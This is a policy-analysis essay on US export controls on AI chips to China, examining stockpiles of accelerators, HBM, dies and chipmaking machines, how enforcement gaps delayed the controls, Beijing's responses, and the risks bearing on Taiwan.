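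Second-hand prices are a poor guide to how useful an old chip would be to the target. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that a used V100 cost $60 by March 2026, a fall of 99.4%, but also describes using V100s to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. The price reflects how badly a V100 compares with new accelerators, which matters little to a country that cannot buy them. Investors are arguing over whether technology companies overstate the useful lives of their chips, and *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that old chips that still work do not prove that the investment earns enough, but a government building a strategic reserve could accept a poor return.

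### What a target can store

Finished accelerators are the stockpile that can be put to use soonest. They need buildings, electricity, networking and spare parts, but no further work at a chip factory. Storing them in a warehouse makes little sense, because they become outdated just as fast there and do no computing. Unless the target is short of electricity or buildings, most of its stockpiled accelerators will already be running in data centres.

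Processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and HBM can't be used until a factory puts them together. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimated that 13 million stacks of HBM would be enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight each. At that ratio, a target with 6,000 stacks of HBM and enough dies for 1,000 accelerators can finish only 750 until more memory arrives.

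Huawei could make processors for 805,000 accelerators a year, partly from stockpiled dies, but lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish that many, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. The scarcest part limits output, so a coalition can neutralise a large stockpile of dies by denying memory alone. Likewise, memory bought early makes the dies that the target's factories produce later more useful. Dies and memory should both keep well in storage, but a processor works only with the generation of memory it was designed for.

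Stockpiling chipmaking machines has a different effect from stockpiling chips, because machines add to domestic output. In the invented case, the target's stock of chips eventually settles at D/r, the level at which domestic output just replaces the chips it retires. That level is 10/0.2, or 50, whether the cut is abrupt or phased, so the 120 units imported during the phase-out don't affect the long-run stock. If the target hoarded machines that raised its output from 10 to 30, its stock would settle at 150.

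Stockpiled chipmaking machines take longer to become useful than stockpiled chips. They need skilled operators, chemicals and parts, many of which come from the same few countries that would impose the denial, and output would fall if those ran short. But machines are the only thing a target could store that would let it expect its decline to stop at a tolerable level, and a target that expects this has much less reason to act before the decline starts.

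### More time, or a deadline

A stockpile gives both sides time. Suppose some important use of AI, such as keeping military systems up to date, needs a stock of 80. The target loses that ability in the third year under the abrupt cut, but keeps it until the tenth under the phased cut. In the seven years between, the target could develop its own supply, either government could change, and the two sides could test each other's promises on small matters.

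Delay is valuable even if nobody uses the time well, because the dispute may end peacefully in the meantime. If each year brought a 15% chance of that, about two-thirds of such disputes would be over within the extra seven years. The stockpile would then raise the overall risk only if it made the target more than three times as likely to act when the date came. This assumes that the target waits until then, which it might not.

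The case against stockpiles is that a shrinking reserve gives leaders a deadline. Factories use up dies and HBM, so dividing the stock by yearly use shows how long it will last. Outsiders make such estimates too. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's store of 2.9 million dies to run out within nine months. A government that knows the date can plan backwards from it. If a crash programme takes 18 months and needs fresh accelerators throughout, it has to start 18 months before the parts run out, and the temptation to act is greatest then. The usual example is Japan's leaders in 1941, who had an oil reserve but no new supply.

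Installed accelerators are less like oil, because using them does not use them up. The target loses them a few at a time, and its researchers can make up for the losses with better algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a stock that shrinks by 20% a year can still do 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. A target with a fixed goal might never reach the exhaustion date, but one trying to keep up with a growing coalition would reach it much sooner.

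More seriously, a stockpile could make a crash programme possible. Suppose a decisive AI system needs a stock of 120. The target cut off abruptly started with 100 and could never have built one, but the phased target has more than 120 from the first year to the fifth, which gives it a five-year window. If the requirement is below 100, phasing only delays the loss of that ability. If it is between 100 and 170, phasing gives the target an ability it would not otherwise have had. If it is 1,000, the stockpile hardly matters. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and better algorithms would keep lowering it.

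If the coalition froze its stock at 500, it would remove most of the target's fear of falling behind, but it would also make a crash programme more worthwhile. A target with 170 has a real chance of outrunning a coalition that has paused at 500, whereas it has little hope against one that has 2,000 and is training as fast as it can. A large stockpile adds to the target's hope of a decisive lead. Inspecting its data centres would address that hope more directly than any change to the export schedule.

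### If the coalition misjudges the stock

The coalition would be working from rough numbers. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales have a 90% range whose upper end is about twice the lower end, and Epoch AI cautions in its data notes against taking the ranges for Huawei's chips "too literally". Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

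Suppose the coalition imposes an abrupt cut on a target that it believes has a stockpile of 100 but actually has 150. After three years the target still has 101, more than the coalition thought it had at the start. The coalition has spent those years expecting the pressure to work and offering little, because it thought the target was weaker. It may also take the target's continued activity as proof of smuggling or a hidden factory, and tighten the controls further or consider an attack. Meanwhile, the target has 50% more to put into a crash programme than the coalition believes.

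The opposite mistake is worse for the timing of negotiations. If the coalition believes the stock is 150 when it is really 100, it will expect the target to fall below 80 in the sixth year, but the target will get there in the third. The coalition's diplomats would think they had three more years to reach a deal when the target's leaders believed they had run out of time. The target could correct the mistake by revealing its true stock, but that would mean admitting that denial was working, and the coalition might then decide to wait for better terms.

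Chips in use are easier to estimate than stored components. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, and the whole site typically needs about twice that. Outsiders can look for power lines, substations and cooling equipment on that scale. A warehouse full of HBM needs no such infrastructure, so the coalition will probably know least about memory and dies, which are also the stocks with the sharpest exhaustion dates.

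## What China stockpiled as the controls tightened

Since 2020 the United States has tightened its chip controls on China in a series of steps, sometimes with no notice and sometimes with as much as four months. Chinese companies used the time to buy far more memory than they could use immediately, and years' worth of some chipmaking machines. They also bought accelerators, but seem to have started using most of them right away.

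| Step | Notice | What Chinese buyers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020: foreign factories need a licence to make Huawei's chips with American technology | 120 days for orders already in production | Chips for companies other than Huawei |
| October 2022: first limits on AI chips and the machines to make them | Two weeks or less | Nvidia's A800 and H800; Japanese and Dutch machines |
| October 2023: limits extended to the A800 and H800 | A month, cut to six days for Nvidia | Nvidia's H20 |
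| December 2024: limits on HBM | 29 days | HBM already attached to weak chips |
| April 2025: licence required for the H20 | None | Chinese accelerators; rented chips abroad |
| November 2026: licence required for foreign data centres that rent many chips to Chinese companies | Three days from public filing, or 90 for existing services | Chinese accelerators; smaller rentals |

The US government also loosened the controls twice. It let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025 and began licensing the more powerful H200 in January 2026.

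### Accelerators

Huawei had the longest notice. After the May 2020 rule, TSMC took no new orders from the company but had 120 days to finish and deliver what was already in production. Huawei bought all the chips it could, mainly for phones and network equipment, and drew on them after deliveries stopped.

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese companies could therefore buy accelerators nearly as good as the best in the world for another year, and at first they had little reason to hurry.

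By the summer of 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba expected tighter rules. The Financial Times reported that August that they had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with only $1 billion due that year. The October 2023 rule covered Nvidia's A800 and H800. Exporters were supposed to have a month before it took effect, but six days after its publication the US government told Nvidia that it applied to the company's chips immediately. Most of what the four companies had ordered for 2024 could no longer legally reach them. Orders are therefore a poor measure of a stockpile, because a coalition can block the chips that have not arrived.

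Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had more memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training them. Chinese companies bought it throughout 2024. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia, without notice, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and this time the surplus chips stayed with Nvidia rather than its Chinese customers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimated that Nvidia still had several hundred thousand H20s to sell when the government allowed sales again a few months later.

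Chinese companies probably brought some of these purchases forward, but there is little sign that they stored the chips. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, deliberately ran its R1 model slowly for users to save computing power. In September 2026, Huawei put off selling its accelerators abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Neither step would have been necessary if the companies had large stocks of spare accelerators.

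### Chipmaking machines

The October 2022 rule also restricted American chipmaking machines, but Chinese factories could still buy them from Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, nine to eleven months after the American rule. Both governments had announced their plans by the end of March 2023, so buyers knew roughly how long they had.

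Later rules opened similar gaps. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its own machine controls because those countries run their own. Patel and colleagues found that the allies often followed six months later or not at all, while Chinese companies placed rush orders for years' worth of equipment. American suppliers lost the sales, and Japanese ones charged extra for quick delivery. Many important suppliers came to earn well over 40% of their revenue in China.

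Huawei bought almost no chipmaking machines in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer two years later. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2024 spending at $7.3 billion, 27% more than the year before. CXMT, the memory maker, expected the United States to put it on a trade blacklist and bought years' worth of machines in 2024. The United States had still not listed it by September 2025, so CXMT could keep buying.

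Hoarding is hard to tell apart from growth, because an expanding factory also buys machines early. But SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, seems to be using most of the machines it bought to expand production rather than storing them. Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called that estimate conservative. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts dozens of large dies.)

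It is also unclear whether China is stockpiling hybrid bonders, a newer kind of machine that joins one layer of silicon directly to another. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers accounted for 45% of revenue at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of one type of hybrid bonder, in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The export controls do not cover these bonders, so Chinese companies may be buying them before a ban they expect. But Huawei would need the machines anyway, because it plans to stack processor layers in its phone chips from 2026 and in its accelerators from 2030.

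### Memory

HBM is the clearest case of hoarding. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced HBM controls on 2 December 2024, after months of press reports that they were coming, and required full compliance from 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement, and other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers, so it had memory to spare and a strong reason to sell it quickly.

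Ordinary demand cannot explain purchases on that scale. Huawei shipped about 507,000 accelerators in 2024, by SemiAnalysis's count. Most were the older Ascend 910B, which needs four stacks of the kind China hoarded, so the company used a little over 2 million stacks that year. Samsung's sales in that one month would have lasted Huawei about three years at the 2024 rate, and more than a year even at the much higher rate SemiAnalysis expected for 2025.

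The figure of 13 million HBM stacks appears in several places but seems to be a single estimate. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) used it in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April report for SemiAnalysis. The September report repeated it, and Epoch AI starts its own model from roughly the same number. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) relayed a looser finding from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production. That finding is compatible with 13 million stacks but also with considerably fewer.

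### Dies from TSMC

Huawei also stockpiled processor dies, though by deception rather than by using a notice period. TSMC had been unable to supply it legally since 2020. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, and ended up with 2.9 million dies, according to an estimate in the April SemiAnalysis report. The Center for Strategic and International Studies put the number at more than 2 million.

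A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make about 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs in 2025, which would use 1.46 million dies. At that rate the whole stockpile would last two years, but Huawei had been drawing on it since 2024. The September 2025 forecast was that the dies would run out within nine months, by June 2026.

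Running out of TSMC's dies matters less than running out of foreign memory, because SMIC can replace the dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that dies would no longer limit Huawei's output. They also noted that in trade talks that year, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

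### Whether the memory has run out

Memory for 1.6 million 910Cs would last about two and a half years at 653,000 chips a year, from January 2025 until the middle of 2027. Yet SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to be short of memory by the end of 2025.

Much of the difference comes from how much of the stockpiled memory ends up in working chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, with the rest going to other Chinese companies, and that Huawei loses a fifth of its memory to faults when packaging it with processors. On those assumptions, the stock is enough for 1.04 million 910Cs, or 19 months of production at the 2025 rate. After subtracting the memory Huawei used for 910Bs and 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates that enough was left at the start of 2026 for 280,000 910Cs, about five months' production.

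Epoch AI assumes that Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. That raises the number of 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 to 430,000, about eight months' production at the old rate. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out by the end of 2026.

Sales figures suggest that China used most of its stockpiled memory sooner. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's production model puts output at 610,000 by the end of 2025 and another 430,000 in 2026, or 1.04 million in all. If both are right, Huawei had memory for only about 130,000 more after March, which it could have used by the summer. The two figures come from separate models and may not be consistent with each other, but the memory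 that China bought before the 2024 control has probably run out or nearly run out.

Most of the memory Huawei had stockpiled was an older type, HBM2E, in 16-gigabyte stacks. Huawei could not have saved it for its newer chips, because each of the four memory sites on the smaller version of the Ascend 950DT needs a faster, 24-gigabyte stack. So Huawei had to keep making the 910C to use up its stockpile.

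### Where the chips went

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Huawei owns the chips there. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much computing equipment the buildings could power. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips. Signs that three of the four were running included moving fans and what looked like water vapour.

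They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. The 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The images cannot show which chips are in the racks, so the estimate depends on the sales figures as well as the cooling units.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By August 2026, Horinger contained about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March. If Huawei's other customers installed their chips as quickly, most of the old memory is now in use in data centres, where a coalition might find it but could no longer deny it to China.

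### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling adds to China's supply after a control takes effect, so it can look like a stockpile that lasts longer than expected. One scheme used a gap in the HBM rule, which covered loose stacks but exempted those already attached to a sufficiently weak chip. According to the April SemiAnalysis report, the distributor CoAsia Electronics sent Samsung's memory to the chip design company Faraday, which had it attached to a cheap processor, probably with very weak solder. Chinese buyers could then remove the memory. Because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, SemiAnalysis believed that the trade had stopped by September 2025.

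Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled memory from those revenues. It treats sales above the two companies' usual level as smuggling, divides that excess revenue by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. A legitimate surge in sales would inflate it, and the method would miss memory smuggled through any other company.

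Smugglers also brought in finished accelerators. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises reporting by The Information that Chinese developers used to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the current standard for frontier training, from smugglers or by renting them abroad. Renting became the more popular option after an American crackdown on smuggling about a year ago.

Rented foreign chips may now give China more computing power than a year of Huawei's output. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of a South China Morning Post story, put the foreign computing power China could access remotely at about a million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total 2026 production at about 880,000 H100-equivalents. But a company cannot stockpile rented computing power. It loses the use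 of the chips when the data centre ends the contract, though it keeps the models it has trained.

The forecast of 2.8 million predates the November rule on rented chips. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, relied on foreign data centres for the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips, according to Parekh's summary. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Some people in the Chinese industry called the rule "a bolt from the blue", although the American press had long expected it. Despite months of warning in Washington, some of those affected may have had very little time to prepare.

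### The rules in December 2026

Besides restricting rentals, the November rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China, according to Morrison Foerster's guide. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the sender reports them. The rule also makes it harder for factories and packaging companies to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip, which is relevant to the trick Huawei used with TSMC. It formally removes most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on trained AI model weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

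The January 2026 policy still governs sales to China itself, and officials can license the H200 case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the licences, returned as chief executive less than a week later, but the November rule stayed in place.

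Beijing had already restricted imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. This may be the largest idle stock of accelerators available to any government. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so those in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, Beijing could probably still get these chips by approving their import, even if Washington stopped all sales tomorrow.

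The $2.4 billion is too little to have paid for all 600,000 chips. It works out to $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in earlier quarters, or it still owns many of the chips, or the count is too high. If Nvidia still owns them, Washington might be able to order it to bring them back. Even 600,000 is far below the 3 million H200s that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned about. That many in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

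### What Huawei can make now

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It reaches the second figure by adding up the memory that Huawei could get from each source:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2024 and 2025 | 430,000 |
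| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans. Half of those chips, about 750,000, will have HBM. That is slightly fewer than in 2025, and more than half of them depend on the leftover foreign memory. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer accelerators in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more memory. It was roughly right about the shortage, but Huawei found a way to sell chips despite it by making the other half without HBM.

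The 950PR can move data to and from memory only half as fast as the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing the user's request, a stage of running a model that depends less on memory speed. Huawei reserves high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which can generate the answer efficiently. A data centre full of 950PRs would have plenty of computing power, but its chips would often be waiting for data.

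Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM once the foreign stock is gone, and Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 may be too high. When Epoch AI published it in September 2026, it assumed that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month to 30,000 by the end of the year. In late November, however, Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. If CXMT is late, Huawei would make fewer 950DTs in 2026 and would begin 2027 with no foreign HBM and little Chinese HBM to replace it.

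Even if CXMT keeps to schedule, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Slower memory and smuggling would add to that. In an optimistic case for 2030, with much faster growth in Chinese memory, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million. China's own supply will therefore probably grow quickly from a very low base but remain far smaller than Nvidia's.

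### How much delay the gaps bought

In the 29 days between the announcement of the HBM control and its enforcement, Samsung sent 7 million HBM stacks to China. With Epoch AI's allowances for other buyers and faulty packaging, that is enough for about 560,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or roughly ten months of production at the 653,000 Huawei was expected to make in 2025. Some of those stacks would have gone to China in an ordinary month, so the delay in enforcement added a little less than that.

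Without those 7 million stacks, Huawei's share of the rest would have been about 4.8 million. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, so it would have run short in the second half of 2025. Instead, the stock lasted into 2026, when Huawei began mass production of the 950PR, which did not need the denied part. The extra months were worth more than the same number at another time because they lasted until Huawei had a substitute.

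From October 2022 to April 2025, Nvidia always had an AI chip it could legally sell in China, except during changeovers between models. The longer gaps between rules on accelerators let Chinese developers train and run models on Nvidia's hardware while Huawei and SMIC built up production, though the developers were not left with a reserve of unused chips. The license requirement for the H20 in April 2025 came without notice and ended Nvidia's legal supply at once, but Washington reversed it within months.

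Stockpiled machines delay the effect of the controls with no clear end, because a machine bought before the Japanese or Dutch controls can keep producing dies for years. Machines bought during a gap of nine to eleven months in 2023 may therefore still be adding to Chinese output in 2030.

These stockpiles look small compared with the coalition's own chip production. The 560,000 910Cs that Huawei could make from a month of panic buying have the computing power of about 425,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about that much computing power every week.

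## Whether the controls have made China feel a closing window

Nvidia now adds about as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei will in all of 2026, so China's leaders have good reason to expect their country to fall further behind. This does not show that they feel they must act first. Outsiders cannot hear the leaders' private discussions, so they have to judge from the leaders' actions.

A government that saw a window closing might bring forward its military plans, threaten other countries' chip supply or start an emergency AI programme. It would also buy every accelerator on sale, because later controls could not take away the chips it already had. A government that expected to do better later would invest in factories that take ten years to pay off, and it might turn down foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers. Either kind of government could subsidise chip factories, and angry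 statements are weak evidence because a government can make them without giving anything up.

### How Beijing answered each step

| American step | Warning | Beijing's first clear response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: AI chips and chipmaking machines | Two weeks or less | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Two months |
| December 2024: HBM | Months of press reports | Ban on selling three minerals to the United States | One day |
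| April 2025: H20 | None | Nothing distinguishable from the tariff war | |
| September 2025: affiliates of blacklisted companies | Little | Rare-earth controls that reached goods made abroad | Nine days |
| November 2026: rented chips | Long reported, but partly unexpected | Longer truce on minerals | About a week |

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the October 2022 controls to a wish in Washington to slow China down so that it would not be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. If China's leaders had shared that view of AI, they would have had strong reason to respond at once. But they waited until December to challenge the controls at the World Trade Organization. In 2023 they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products and began requiring export licences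 for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The delay may have had little to do with chips, since the Communist Party's five-yearly congress opened nine days after the rule came out and Xi Jinping was due to meet President Biden in November.

China retaliated one day after the HBM control was announced, although it had seen this control coming for longer than any other. According to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the retaliation barred sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States "in principle" and tightened checks on graphite. Officials had presumably prepared it in advance, so the months of warning seem to have given Beijing time to plan its retaliation as well as to buy memory. But Washington also blacklisted about 140 companies on the day it announced the HBM control, and China may have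 been responding to that.

The April 2025 step is useless as a test because it coincided with a tariff war. China did punish American companies that month. It put 16 under an export ban (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and, on 4 April, put 11 on a separate blacklist (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). But those measures answered the tariffs that President Trump had announced on 2 April. Washington did not tell Nvidia about the H20 restriction until 9 April, and by then each country was raising tariffs on the other every few days.

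The November 2026 rule, the newest step, drew China's mildest response so far. Morrison Foerster noted that parts of the rule surprised the industry. China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to end on 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, it extended the suspension by two months on 24 November.

Five cases are too few to settle much, but the amount of warning does not predict how sharply China reacted in them. The state of the wider trade dispute and the strength of the tools available to Beijing are somewhat better predictors.

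### The affiliates rule

The United States restricts exports to companies on a blacklist, but until September 2025 a blacklisted company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not listed. The affiliates rule, published on 30 September, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) calls it the 50% ownership rule. It applied across Chinese industry and was only partly about chips.

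On 9 October China's commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need its licence to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. It would review applications for uses in advanced chips case by case. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) describes this claim to authority outside China as an escalation from Beijing's earlier, mostly reactive controls. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. The two presidents met on 30 October, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year, including the affiliates rule, which had been in force for about six weeks.

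This is the clearest case of China threatening other countries' chip supply, which is one of the signs of urgency, but the details look more like bargaining. The part that covered foreign-made goods was not due to take effect until 1 December, which left more than seven weeks for talks, and China gave it up as soon as it got something in return. A government in despair about its position would have had less reason to allow so much time for talks.

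China may still have felt a narrower kind of urgency. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) suggests that China's economic leverage may diminish over time. Once other countries open their own mines and refineries, a threat to withhold rare earths will worry them less, so China has some reason to use that threat while it works. But this window concerns trade talks, and China can act on it without force or a crash programme.

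Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that the rare-earth controls "spooked" the American administration into a technological détente, and worries that it is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. Chinese officials learned from the episode that they could get a sudden American step reversed within weeks. The next such step should frighten them less, because a state that expects to undo its losses by bargaining has little need to act before they arrive.

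Beijing's sharp reply was a response to more than the rule's suddenness. The rule was also very broad, and it came during a trade truce, when Beijing had reason to see it as bad faith. If Washington had extended the blacklist to subsidiaries in four quarterly steps, it might have met the same response at the second step.

Neither side has repealed its measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold only until 10 January 2027. China's suspensions for the 27 American companies expire at about the same time, and its suspension for minerals expires on 27 January. The first truce was for a year but the renewals are for two months, so both governments now face a new deadline every few weeks.

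### Why China turned down chips

China's handling of the H20 and H200 chips is the best evidence that the controls have not given it a now-or-never incentive to act. Soon after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. In August, Chinese officials discouraged the country's companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

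The much better H200 fared about the same at first. Washington began licensing it in January 2026, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). If the later count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, nearly all of them must have arrived in the four months after his testimony.

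Beijing had begun to relent that summer. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that it would allow limited purchases to ease a bottleneck in training, while analysts said it still aimed at self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each brought in about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, about ten times as many, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the companies had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* added that Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run the rest.

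One explanation is that Beijing was confident in Chinese chips, more plausibly those of the 2030s than today's. It cannot have been confident about the present supply, or there would have been no bottleneck to ease. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found that by late October the mainland price quoted for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year. A Chinese university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan, or about $60,000, for a single card. But every H200 that ByteDance installs is an order Huawei does not get. Beijing seems willing to hold back its AI developers for a few years to secure customers for its chipmakers, which makes sense only if it expects to have those years.

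Another possibility is that the refusals were a bargaining tactic. After China rejected the H20, Washington offered the H200, and Chinese negotiators had meanwhile asked for looser controls on HBM, which would have helped Huawei more than finished Nvidia chips would. This explanation fits the events of 2025 quite well but those of 2026 less well, because Beijing kept blocking most H200s even after the better offer. Washington also changed its mind after heavy lobbying by Nvidia, which would have lobbied whatever China did.

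Rented chips abroad probably did more than Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory to make it easier for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's chips. They gave Chinese developers about a million H100-equivalents that Beijing did not have to approve at the border. The stockpile may also have helped. When Beijing turned away the H20, Huawei had enough foreign memory for many months of production, and when Beijing let in some H200s a year later, that memory was nearly gone. This timing suggests a link, but most of the H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong in November, when Huawei had even less foreign memory.

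Beijing's wish to protect Huawei best explains its patience, and the stockpile and the rented chips made that patience possible. The next few months should help show how much the rented chips mattered, because the November rule restricts them and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s. If Beijing now lets in the chips held in Hong Kong, its earlier patience depended on having another supply. If it leaves them there through 2027, its leaders are in less of a hurry than almost any American analyst assumes.

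### The military timetable and Taiwan

Xi has ordered China's forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the year some AI executives expected AGI. The Communist Party had already made 2027 a milestone for the armed forces in October 2020, two years before the first controls on AI chips, and the date has not changed since.

Military pressure on Taiwan has grown. USCC's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports 22 Chinese military flights across the middle of the Taiwan Strait in 2020 and 1,472 in 2024. The flights became routine in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei. The chip controls came two months later, so they cannot have started the trend, though they may have helped sustain it.

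Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the best case that chips could nevertheless give China a reason to hurry. The United States depends on Taiwan's factories for its AI chips, while export controls have left China with less to lose if those factories stop. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, but they will not make the United States meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. A war or blockade would therefore do more damage to American AI now than in the 2030s, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call this a "shrinking window of opportunity" for China. How fast the window shrinks depends on construction in Arizona, so denying China chips more gradually would not keep it open longer.

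They also give reasons for doubt. Taiwan is above all a political issue for Beijing, China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals have raised questions about whether its army is ready. Chinese leaders may also think that AGI is hype.

Pham and Scholten expect the danger of war to come later, once China no longer needs foreign chip suppliers. China could not run a captured TSMC factory without them, and TSMC and ASML can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. This dependence deters China, but export controls push it to replace those suppliers, and once it has, it will have less to lose from a war. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue.

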